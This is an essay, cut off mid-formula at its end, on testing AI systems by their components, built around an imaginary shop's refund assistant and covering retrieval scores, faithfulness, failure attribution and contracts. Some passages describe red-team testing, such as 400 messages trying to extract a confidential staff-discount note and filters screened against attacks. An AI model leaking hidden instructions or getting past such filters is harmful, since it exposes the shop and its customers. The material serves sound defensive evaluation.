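# Testing AI systems by their components: when it works, and why complex architectures and supply chains resist it

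## What are the components of an AI system, and what does it mean to test one?

Component testing of an AI system means measuring its parts separately, not just the finished product. Software engineers have long worked this way, checking small pieces of code, then the connections between them, and finally the whole program. Builders of AI products have adopted the practice because their products also have many parts. A chatbot on a company's website, for example, contains a language model, stored instructions, a search over the company's documents, filters that block unwanted text, and the ordinary code that connects them. The parts often come from several firms. It is an open question how much anyone can conclude about the product from tests of its parts.

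The model is the trained network that turns an input into an output, without the software around it. Here it is a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. The AI system is the complete product that people use, including the model and everything that shapes its inputs, outputs and actions. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, calls the model the core engine and the system the product around it. The same weakness can cause different harms depending on the system. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, the same tendency can produce an invented refund policy, and a chatbot with the power to act can pay out the wrong refund. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Canadian airline whose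 chatbot promised customers discounts that did not exist, and the airline later bore the liability.

A system is also more than a list of its parts. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, a survey of products that combine models with other software, write such a product as

AI system = f(L, C, D)

where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components and D is the design that connects them. D is easy to forget, because nobody can buy it or take it out of the box. Suppose a product has a filter and a document search. If the filter runs before the search, it checks the user's message but never the documents. If it runs afterwards, it can check both. The parts are the same and the product is different.

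### A shop's assistant

The example throughout is an imaginary online shop that sells kitchen goods. Four outside firms supply components for its customer-service assistant. A moderation company provides an input filter and an output filter. A search company provides the retriever, which finds relevant passages in the shop's documents. An AI developer rents out the language model. A payments company provides the refund tool. The shop is the integrator, the organisation that assembles the components into a working system. It owns the documents and wrote the connecting code and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every request.

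This design is ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* shows a similar one, in which several checks, including a moderation service, screen each message before the model can start a refund. PayPal offers a ready-made refund tool for AI agents.

Now a customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid, gives the order number, 4417, and asks for her money back.

The input filter checks this message for abuse, attempts to manipulate the assistant, and sensitive details such as card numbers. It finds none and passes the text on unchanged.

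The retriever receives the same text. The search company's software has already cut the shop's documents into short passages and converted each one into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the customer's message in the same way. Then, in the standard method that Chen and colleagues describe, it scores each passage p against the query q by cosine similarity:

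cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The retriever returns the five passages with the highest scores. One of them contains the shop's rule that customers can get a full refund for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery.

The shop's code now puts together a single input for the model: the system prompt, the five passages, the customer's message, the record of order 4417 and a description of the refund tool. The model's output at this point is a structured request that names the refund tool, the order number and the amount, £40. The model moves no money. As OpenAI's *Function calling* explains, a model only passes data to the application, and the application's code takes the action. The shop's code checks that the amount is below £100, the level above which an employee has to approve a refund, and forwards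 the request to the payments company. (Human approval of large refunds is also OpenAI's advice.)

The refund tool receives an order number and an amount, pays £40 and returns a confirmation. The code sends that confirmation back to the model along with everything from before, and the model writes a short reply to the customer. Finally, the output filter checks the reply, finds nothing objectionable and releases it. In some products, the output filter also checks requests to tools before they are sent. The shop's filter checks only text meant for customers, so it runs after the refund tool has already paid the £40.

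### Component, integration and end-to-end tests

A component test measures one component, either alone or by comparing the system with and without it. For example, a tester could give the refund tool an order number and an amount of £40, using a practice account, and check that it refunds exactly £40.

An integration test joins two or more components and runs them on the inputs they actually pass to each other. The tester might give the model the kettle message and the five passages, then check that the resulting request contains order number 4417 and the amount £40, in a format the refund tool accepts. Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, ran an integration test on a prototype assistant for drivers. Their test customer gave a new phone number and asked for an update. The engineers checked the trace, a log of every step the assistant took, to see whether it had called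 the right database tool with the right number, so they did not need to grade the wording of the reply.

The same engineers often replace the language model with a mock, a stand-in that returns responses written in advance. A real model can answer the same message differently on different runs, and the mock removes that variation. If the mock always requests a £40 refund for order 4417, the test can show that the shop's code delivers the request correctly, but not that the real model would have made it, which may be what the tester most wants to know. Kohl and colleagues warn that an integration test with every component mocked provides little insight into the integration.

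An end-to-end test gives the assembled system realistic inputs and judges only its outputs or actions. "Acceptance test" and "output test" mean much the same thing. Singapore AISI recommends that testers access the system the way its users do, with all the tools and filters in place, but in an environment isolated from live services. For the shop, this means using a fictitious customer and order, and a payment account with no real money in it. The tester has to check the account as well as the reply, because the system could fail to make a refund but still send a message confirming it.

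### Testing a component alone, and testing by removal

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that build products on language models. It gives two ways to test a component. The tester can run the component in isolation, or can remove or disable it and observe how the product's performance changes, a method known as ablation.

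The retriever suits isolation well. The tester needs a set of customer questions and, for each question, an answer key listing the passages that the retriever ought to find. Two scores follow:

precision = relevant passages returned / all passages returned

recall = relevant passages returned / all relevant passages in the documents

Say the shop's documents hold three passages relevant to a question, and the retriever returns five passages, two of them relevant. Precision is 2/5, or 40%, and recall is 2/3, or about 67%. IMDA suggests starting with recall, because language models tend to be good at ignoring irrelevant passages. This is sensible, but the retriever's pass mark then depends on an assumption about the model, which the tester never ran. The answer key can also make the scores misleading. An easy way to make a key is to generate each question from a passage and treat that passage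 as the correct result. If the shop has two overlapping pages on damaged goods, the retriever may return the one that isn't in the key and be marked wrong, even though that page also answers the question.

Filters are also well suited to component testing. The tester collects messages that the input filter should block and messages it should let through, then counts the misses and false alarms. Many filters give each message a score and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse, but it also blocks more customers who are angry without being abusive.

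Developers can also test a model on its own in this sense by writing its inputs by hand. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a business plan includes single sign-on, a way of logging in to several services at once, paired with a retrieved passage that mentions only shared workspaces and priority support. An assistant that must rely on its documents should decline to confirm, and a plain yes is the failing answer. The shop could do the same with a passage on delivery times and a question about refunds, without running its retriever.

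A system prompt can't be tested on its own, because it is text that does nothing until a model processes it. IMDA therefore recommends ablation, which means running the same test messages with and without the prompt and comparing the results. For example, the shop's documents might include a staff note on how large a discount employees may offer unhappy customers, and the system prompt might forbid the assistant to reveal it. The tester sends 400 messages that try to extract the note, first without the prompt and then with it. In this invented example, the assistant reveals the note 60 times (15%) without the prompt and 8 times (2%) with it, so the prompt reduces the leak rate by 13 percentage points. The tester should also include some ordinary questions, since a prompt that made the assistant refuse everything would prevent all leaks too.

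Ablation measures what a component contributes given all the other components. Suppose the output filter already catches any reply that mentions staff discounts. Removing the system prompt would then barely change what customers see, and a careless tester might conclude that the prompt is useless. Likewise, an input filter can score very well in isolation but show no effect under ablation if the model refuses the same messages anyway. Both results are correct, because the isolated test measures what the filter can do, while ablation measures what it adds to this particular assistant.

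Some components, such as an assistant's language model, cannot be removed for a test because the system does not work without them. A tester can replace them with alternatives instead. OpenAI advises developers to build a first version with the most capable model available and then try smaller models to see whether the results are still acceptable.

### Where one component ends and the next begins

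Published lists of an AI system's components differ. OpenAI's guide lists the model, its tools and its instructions as the three core components of an agent. IMDA lists the input filter, the output filter, the system prompt, the external knowledge base and the model. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) includes the data because it shapes how a model behaves. Kohl and colleagues treat an entire agent as one component when it belongs to a team of agents.

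Two people can list different components for the same AI system without either being mistaken. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that what counts as a component depends on how much of the system the observer can see and on the level of detail they choose. In their example, a moderation service may look like a single component to an outside auditor, while someone with internal access finds a model, filters on its output, review queues and layers of customisation for different clients.

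In the shop's case, this means the same test can have two names. When the moderation company runs its finished service on realistic messages, that is an end-to-end test for the company and a component test for the shop. If the company's model and its review queue work badly together, the company has an integration problem, which the shop experiences only as a bad filter.

The choice of boundaries also determines which interactions a component test can detect. If the shop treats the retriever and the model as one component that answers questions from documents, a test of that component covers the handover between them. If it treats them as two, the handover needs a separate integration test. A practical rule is to count as a component anything the shop can replace or change separately. Under this rule, the components are the two filters, the retriever, the documents, the model, the system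 prompt, the refund tool and the connecting code. The shop can't divide the parts it buys any further because it can't, for example, switch off a review queue on the moderation company's servers. Neumann and Singh point out that each party in such an arrangement typically sees only the portion it manages, and that usually no one can observe all the components and their interactions.

A good result for one component does not show that the whole system works. Xia and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises objects during parking. Testing it does not establish that the car is safe, because the car must also manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles. The harder case is when every component on the shop's list passes its own test: the filters block what they should and let ordinary complaints through, the retriever finds the right passages, the model answers correctly from the passages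 it gets, and the refund tool pays exactly the amount in each request. What would these results show about the assistant as a whole?

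## What can component tests show that end-to-end tests cannot?

Suppose the shop's assistant mishandles one conversation in 10,000. A tester who runs only end-to-end tests has to wait for such a conversation to come up by chance, which takes longer than most people expect.

### Rare failures

Let p be the probability that a single trial fails, and assume that trials are independent and p stays constant. A trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

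1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who wants to see at least one failure with probability c sets this expression equal to c and solves for n:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01%, n is about 30,000 at c = 95% and about 92,000 at c = 99.99%. When p is small, n at c = 95% is about 3/p, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

A footnote in IMDA's Starter Kit gives a much lower number, roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence. The number comes from a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI. The article appeared in a report by IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, on a 2025 pilot in which specialist firms tested 17 AI applications. But 10,000 is just 1/0.0001, the number of trials that produces one failure on average. The chance of seeing at least one failure in that many trials is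 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%, so more than a third of testers who followed the footnote would get a clean result from a system with exactly the failure rate they were looking for. Mohiuddin's point was that brute-force testing is impractical, and the correct number strengthens that point because it is higher.

Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases. With 300 cases, the chance of catching a failure that occurs in 0.01% of cases is about 3%. If all 300 pass, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

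A component test can get around this when the failure depends on a rare condition that the tester can create directly. Suppose the shop's refund tool has a bug that makes it pay again half the time when it receives a second request for an order it has already refunded. Such duplicates arise in one conversation in 5,000, so customers trigger the bug in one conversation in 10,000. Random end-to-end testing needs 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding it. A tester who sends duplicate requests straight to the tool needs five, because the chance that at least one triggers the bug is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

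Better-designed end-to-end tests do find more failures. *Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks* (Bhagat, Shastry et al., 2025) generated descriptions of how a system should behave in varied scenarios and turned them into test cases, which exposed failure rates twice as high as hand-built datasets did. An end-to-end tester can also stage rare situations, such as having the fictitious customer ask for the same refund twice. But the model may well detect the first refund and not request another, so the tool never receives the duplicate. The bug then stays hidden until the shop changes its model or system prompt and duplicates start reaching the tool.

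Somebody had to think of duplicates to design the five-trial test, whereas random conversations can turn up a problem that nobody thought of. The test also doesn't measure the failure rate that customers experience, which depends on how often duplicates reach the tool. The tester can only learn that from the assembled assistant.

One failure in 10,000 may be tolerable for kettle refunds, but not for aircraft controls. Two papers from 1993 showed that black-box testing, which checks outputs without looking inside the system, quickly becomes impractical as reliability requirements get stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. With one copy running, the expected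 wait for the first failure would be 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still be 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a long run without failures is worth. For an observer with no other evidence, they derived the probability that a system which has worked for time t₀ will work for a further time t:

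R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t = t₀ gives a probability of one half. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the shop has an even chance of another 10,000 without one and a one-in-ten chance of another 90,000. Prior evidence can improve these odds, but nearly all the confidence would then have to come from that evidence rather than from the test. In one of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the tester has time for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to believe that the system meets the requirement before testing starts.

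Component tests do not remove this limit. Butler and Finelli argued that testing each part to a modest standard and multiplying the failure rates works only if the parts fail independently, and that confirming independence at such levels would take as long as testing the whole system. Littlewood and Strigini added that engineers usually calculate a system's reliability from a model of how its parts fit together, and that because this model comes from the design, it leaves out anything the designer overlooked.

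Component testing can make the most dangerous part of a system small enough to check. Littlewood and Strigini recommended isolating safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems. They also mention that British nuclear guidelines never assumed safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, a level that about 30,000 trials without a failure can support. The shop's £100 limit is a simple example of an isolated function. It is a few lines of ordinary code that always give the same result for the same amount, so a tester can try £99.99, £100 and £100.01, read the code, and be nearly certain that it works. Getting the same assurance from conversations with the assistant would take more work.

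### Right answers from the wrong documents

A customer asks a shop's AI assistant how to descale her kettle. The shop has a care sheet for it: boil equal parts vinegar and water, leave for 20 minutes, then rinse. The retriever misses the sheet and returns five passages about coffee machines, but the model gives the correct instructions anyway because it learned about descaling in training. The reply passes an end-to-end test. Later, the shop starts selling a kettle with a lining that vinegar damages. The retriever misses the new kettle's care sheet too, and the assistant recommends vinegar.

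The retriever's recall exposes the fault at once, since it found none of the one relevant passage. For the model, testers use a second measure, which IMDA calls a grounding score and many tools call faithfulness:

faithfulness = claims in the reply that the retrieved passages support / all claims in the reply

The reply makes four claims: use equal parts vinegar and water, boil the mixture, leave it for 20 minutes, and rinse. One of the coffee-machine passages says that owners should rinse any appliance after descaling. This supports one of the four claims, so faithfulness is 25%, even though the whole reply is correct.

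Four possible outcomes for the same question show why a tester needs both scores:

| What happens | Recall | Faithfulness | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retriever finds the care sheet and the model follows it | 100% | 100% | Right |
| The retriever misses it and the model answers from its training | 0% | 25% | Right |
| The retriever misses it and the model repeats the coffee-machine instructions | 0% | 100% | Wrong |
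| The retriever finds it but the model ignores it and recommends baking soda | 100% | 0% | Wrong |

An end-to-end test can't distinguish the first outcome from the second, or the third from the fourth. Yet the third calls for work on the retriever, and the fourth for work on the model or its instructions. The third also shows that the word "faithfulness" can mislead, because a reply can be perfectly faithful to the wrong document.

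IMDA describes an open-source tool, DeepEval, that measures faithfulness by having a language model list the claims in a reply and judge each one against the passages. This needs no answer key, but the judge can make mistakes, so people have to check a sample of its verdicts. The AI Verify Foundation warns that "faithfulness" can refer to two measures. Some tools count the claims that the passages support, and others count those that the passages do not contradict. In the kettle case, nothing in the text about coffee machines contradicts the advice on vinegar, so the second kind of tool would report 100% instead of 25%. A shop that wants its assistant to stick to its documents needs the first kind.

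Lucky answers of this sort are common. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the retrieved passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. This seems to be mostly because the models had learned the answers in training.

Some systems do reveal their retrieval faults in end-to-end tests. In an experiment from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model had instructions to answer only from the passages it received. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer any of 147 questions. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers if it had no documents, but replied that it lacked enough information when the retriever had missed the relevant passage. The model was about six percentage points more accurate without any documents than with normal retrieval, although the comparison is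 rough because the two conditions needed different instructions. An end-to-end test would show these retrieval faults as a large number of refusals. Whether a bad retriever is visible from outside therefore depends partly on the system prompt, and developers who loosen the prompt to reduce refusals may be hiding the problem.

The same reasoning applies beyond document search. Changi General Hospital in Singapore uses an application that extracts key facts from medical reports and recommends how to monitor the patient. Testers first compared the final output with an expert's version. The AI Verify Foundation reports that the testing firm Softserve added two intermediate checks during the pilot. One compared the extracted facts with the correct ones. The other used the decision tree behind the medical guideline to work out which recommendation those facts implied. If the application reads four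 polyps as three, but both numbers lead to the same branch of the tree, the recommendation will still be right and only the first check will reveal the error. Both checks ran as ordinary scripts, without a language model as judge. They took extra effort, which the foundation considers worthwhile mainly when the stakes are high.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A wrong answer about a kettle has two main possible causes. When an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and calls tools as it goes, produces a bad result, there can be a hundred. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a conventional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent can go wrong silently and carry on to a bad result. In principle, a record of what each component did should let a developer find the cause.

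Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested how well this works in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts identified the decisive error, which is the earliest error whose correction, with later steps adjusted to match, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels. They were unsure about 15–30% of them and discussed those until they agreed.

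The researchers next asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. Accuracy was highest for the agent (53.5%) when the model saw the whole log at once, and highest for the step (14.2%) when it saw the log one step at a time. Random guesses, averaged the same way, score about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the model did well above chance on the agent but only slightly above it on the step. On logs of more than 90 steps, accuracy for the step fell to nearly zero.

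The results were more useful when combined across many failures. In the one hand-designed system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer could use that to decide which agent to repair first, even though the methods were unreliable on any single failure.

Scores are much higher on newer benchmarks, partly because of how researchers build them. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, has 12,326 failed runs. Its developers took successful runs, inserted an error at a known step, and kept the runs that then failed, so they know which step is faulty without months of expert work. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, gave 311 of these runs to three models. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

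They then tried a simple classifier that looks at the words of each step separately, without comparing steps. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs, so the inserted errors evidently had a recognisable style. The agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error, which gave away the error's location. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7–100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers filled in the missing reasoning. A developer who chose such a model for its original score would therefore greatly overestimate its ability to find faulty steps.

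Failures that agents produce by themselves are a more informative test than inserted errors, because they are the kind a shop's assistant would have. Another benchmark, AFTraj, includes 55 of these natural failures. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each located the first faulty turn in 54.5% of them, the best result among these methods as of October 2026, and the word classifier did so in 20%. The method with the best overall score on AFTraj, 62%, found only 31% of the natural failures. These numbers are imprecise because there are only 55 cases, and they don't measure progress since the 14.2% of 2025 because that result came from a different benchmark. GPT-4.1 is a 2025 model, and stronger ones may well do better.

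Some of those misses may reflect how the models were scored. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on only 16.2%, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts often disagreed about what the agents should have done. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web will blame different steps from one who is happy for them to write code. The models did far better than chance when they were scored on how well their ranking of suspect steps matched the experts' combined ranking. On the hand-designed system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.13 for random rankings. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they were by accepting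 only one step as correct.

That conclusion probably goes too far. Marking every contributing step invites more disagreement than choosing the one that mattered most. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the critical error in 486 failures. Their agreement was almost perfect on 400 customer-service tasks, with a kappa of 0.91, and lower on 86 long programming tasks, with a kappa of 0.67. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. A shop's assistant, with its written policies and fairly short conversations, seems closer to the customer-service tasks, so its failures may be easier to locate than those of a team of agents doing open-ended research.

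In all these experiments, a person or a model reads a log. Someone who can control the components can do better by changing one of them and running the conversation again. *AgenTracer* (2025) labeled failures this way, correcting steps in failed runs to see which correction led to success. For the kettle question, the shop could give the model the right care sheet. If the reply is then correct, the retriever was at fault.

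Even this does not always single out one cause. Say the shop used to give refunds for damaged goods within 60 days, shortened the period to 30, and left the old page among its documents. A customer writes on day 45. The retriever returns both pages, the model relies on the old one, and the assistant promises a refund that the shop no longer offers. Deleting the old page would fix this, as would a retriever that leaves out superseded pages or a model that checks which page is newer. Rerunning the conversation with any one of these changes gives the right reply, so the reruns don't identify a single faulty component. The component scores don't reveal a fault either. The retriever found the current policy, so its recall is 100%, and the old page supports everything in the reply, so the model's faithfulness is also 100%.

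## When do test results for the parts add up to a result for the whole?

Test results for the parts add up when each part correctly handles everything that the part before it can send. Engineers express this condition with contracts, which state what a component assumes about its input and what it guarantees to do if that assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives an example similar to the shop's assistant. An agent assumes that a policy service sends it valid authorisation data, and guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorised limit. The agent breaks this contract only if it refunds too much when the data are valid, so it is not in breach if it refunds too much because the service sent the wrong limit.

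Contracts combine by a simple rule, which Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply to aircraft software:

If one component guarantees A, and another guarantees P whenever A holds, then the two together guarantee P.

A longer chain works the same way. If each guarantee implies the next component's assumption, the last guarantee holds whenever the first assumption does.

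### A tax return in three steps

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, illustrate this with a program that prepares tax returns. It has three components, and their contracts might read:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Income | The taxpayer's records are complete | The correct taxable income |
| Deductions | The income figure is correct | The correct deductions for that income |
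| Report | Both figures are correct | A correct tax return |

Say a taxpayer earned $52,000 and paid $2,000 of it into a pension that the tax rules exclude, so her income for tax purposes is $50,000. An invented rule allows a deduction of 10% on incomes up to $50,000 and 5% above that, so the program should deduct $5,000. If the income component has a bug and doesn't subtract the pension payment, it passes on $52,000, and the deductions component returns 5% of that, or $2,600. The deduction is wrong, but the deductions component applied the rule correctly to the number it received. Under the contracts, the fault is in the income component, so a developer should look there.

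The guarantees have to hold for every input that the assumptions allow, and a developer can't show that by testing a few hundred incomes. For short tax code, a developer can show it in the same way as for the shop's £100 limit.

The links between contracts need checking too. If the income component sends its figure in cents and the deductions component expects dollars, each can pass all its own tests and the return will still be wrong. A format check won't catch the error, since both figures are whole numbers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that contracts are not enough if information changes meaning between components. According to the same paper, when the links do hold, developers who replace one component may only have to show that the new one satisfies the old contract, instead of verifying the whole system again.

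### Why learned components rarely have contracts

The shop's refund tool has a one-sentence specification: pay exactly the requested amount to the customer who placed the order. The language model has no comparable specification. Kästner and colleagues argue that this is to be expected, because developers turn to machine learning precisely when they can't write down the rule. Their example is photo-captioning software. No rule determines which captions are correct, and two people may rate the same caption differently.

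Even when everyone agrees on the right answer, nobody expects a model to give it every time. A 2% error rate means a tax program has a bug, but it may be excellent for a model. However, a score of 98% on test questions is a poor guarantee for the next component, because it doesn't show which of the model's answers are wrong.

Kästner and colleagues then object to their own argument, noting that ordinary software rarely has complete specifications either. Most documentation is informal, covers only part of what a component does, and leaves out side effects. Engineers manage because they can usually work out what a component ought to do when the question comes up. On this view, learned components have the same problem as ordinary software, but to a greater degree.

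The example of the shop's assistant at least partly supports the milder view. Nobody can specify a good reply to an angry customer, but the shop can require that every refund request names a real order and doesn't exceed what the customer paid. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) treats each call to a language model as a contract made up of such constraints, and grades how firmly the program enforces them. A constraint is "prompt-only" if the developer only asks the model to respect it, and "code-checked" if ordinary code inspects the reply. The shop's £100 limit is code-checked. The code will stop a larger request whatever the model writes, so the limit needs no assumption about the model. No such check can establish whether the kettle's lid was really cracked.

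### When good specifications still collide

Contracts can also fail to combine in software with no learned parts. Kästner and colleagues describe two plugins for a blog. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other replaces the characters ":]" with a smiley. Each works correctly on its own. If the smiley plugin runs first, it converts the last two characters of the weather tag. The weather plugin then no longer recognises the tag, and readers see "[:weather" followed by a smiley.

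Software engineers call this a feature interaction. Telephone companies ran into many of them in the early 1990s when, for example, a call to a busy line could trigger both call forwarding and call waiting.

Better contracts would not easily have prevented the problem with the plugins. If each plugin's contract required the original blog post as input, the two could never run one after the other. If each contract allowed for any change that another plugin might have made, it could guarantee nothing about what happens to the blogger's text. Someone has to check the plugins in combination, and 20 plugins have more than a million possible combinations. Once someone notices the clash, they can easily fix it by running the weather plugin first. Kästner and colleagues also suggest that each plugin come with a test that developers run while the other plugins are active. The weather plugin's test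 would then fail as soon as someone installed the smiley plugin.

The parts of an AI agent can also be reasonable separately but conflict when combined. Developers extend agents with "skills", which are packages of written instructions for particular tasks. *SkillFusion* (2026) gives the example of two spreadsheet skills by different authors. One recommends an add-on library called openpyxl, and the other allows only the tools that come with the programming language. An agent that loads both has to break one instruction or find some compromise.

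Testing every pair of components may not be enough either. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran an agent with all 32 combinations of five components and found that three of them had a joint effect that their individual and pairwise effects did not explain. The evidence is weak, since the estimate was 0.175 with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352, and the paper calls the finding exploratory.

### Contracts for systems with learned parts

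When a learned component has no specification, testers can work one out from what the rest of the system needs from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network estimates from a camera image how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A controller then steers the plane straight, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

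The researchers first modelled the controller and the plane's movement as a set of states, without the network. They let the network's estimates take any value and had a program find every sequence of estimates that could lead to an unsafe state. Ruling out those sequences gives the weakest assumption, which is the loosest requirement on the network that still keeps the plane safe. In the coarsest version of the model, the controller and plane had 99 states and the assumption had seven.

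This requirement is more lenient than requiring accurate estimates. Suppose the plane is well to the right of the line and pointing further right. The network's estimate can wrongly place the plane near the middle, as long as it gets the direction right, because the controller will turn left either way. The method therefore produces a usable specification for a component that had none, and nobody has to define how close an estimate must be to count as correct.

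Păsăreanu and colleagues judged it infeasible to prove that the network meets the specification, because the network was too complex and they could not model everything the camera might capture. They proposed monitoring the network's estimates during operation instead. The monitor has to be stricter than the original assumption because it has access only to the estimates, not to the plane's true position. A real aircraft would also need a safe response when the monitor raises an alarm. The whole argument depends on a simplified model of how the plane moves.

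*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) relies on guarantees from suppliers. In its example, an automatic braking system measures the distance to the car in front with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera uses machine learning and has no guarantee. If the true distance is 20 metres, the radar might read 19.8, the laser 20.3 and the camera 55, giving a median of 20.3. When two of the three readings are accurate, the median always falls within their range, so the camera can't make it inaccurate, however wrong the camera is.

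That proof covers wide cars in clear weather. Vin and colleagues could then use all their simulated tests on the remaining conditions, which gave a stronger guarantee than running the same number of tests on the whole system. They had to assume that the manufacturers' guarantees were true and that the simulator resembled real driving. If heavy spray from the road disturbs the laser on a dry day and the laser's maker never considered that, the proof no longer applies.

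Another approach avoids overlap from the start. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) combines separately trained components only if no two of them are responsible for the same event, a condition the blog plugins would not have met.

### Multiplying accuracies

Most AI components have an accuracy score and no contract. Suppose a system has three stages and each is correct on 95% of its inputs. If their errors are independent, meaning that an error in one stage makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, all three stages are correct in

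0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 85.7%

of cases. Without independence, the three scores fix only a range. Out of 1,000 cases, each stage gets 50 wrong. If these are the same 50 cases every time, all three stages are correct in 950, or 95%. If no two stages ever fail on the same case, 150 cases contain an error and only 85% are free of one.

The range gets wider as stages are added:

| Stages, each 95% accurate | Errors never coincide | Errors independent | Errors always coincide |
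|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 85.7% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |

With 20 stages, the component scores alone barely constrain the reliability of the whole system. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, point out that the lower limit for m stages drops to zero once their average reliability falls to 1 − 1/m, as it does for four stages that each work 75% of the time. To narrow the range without assuming independence, they measured how often stages succeeded together. For a four-stage system, using fourteen measured rates instead of ten raised the guaranteed minimum from 24.6% to 41.2%. But measuring joint success requires running the stages together, which is no longer component testing.

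Even a precise figure for "all stages correct" isn't the accuracy of the final answer, because later stages can repair or ignore earlier errors. Kästner and colleagues note that some models learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs. For the shop, suppose the retriever finds the right passage 95% of the time, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has that passage. Let r be the share of questions that the model gets right when the retriever has missed. The accuracy of the final answer is then

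0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × r

This gives 90.25% if the model never recovers from a miss. If it always recovers, the result is 95.25%, slightly better than either component's own score. If r is in the 35–62% range from *Sufficient Context*, the result is 92–93%. The usual component tests don't measure r, since one scores the retriever and the other gives the model good passages. To measure r, a tester has to give the model the passages that the retriever returns when it fails.

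### Two filters that never missed

Errors that fall on the same cases help a chain of stages, because fewer cases are spoiled overall, but they weaken layers of protection, because an attack succeeds only if every layer misses it. Safety engineers call the use of several layers defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes as standard in fields such as nuclear power. The approach is attractive because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the miss rates of independent layers multiply.

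Suppose the shop adds a second input filter, and each filter blocks all of about 300 test attacks. By the trial-count formula, the shop can conclude with 95% confidence that a given filter misses fewer than 1% of such attacks. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing, and the limit for the pair is still 1%. The shop can't multiply the two limits to get 0.01% unless the filters' misses are independent.

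Most real cases lie in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two components with error rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have correlation ρ:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

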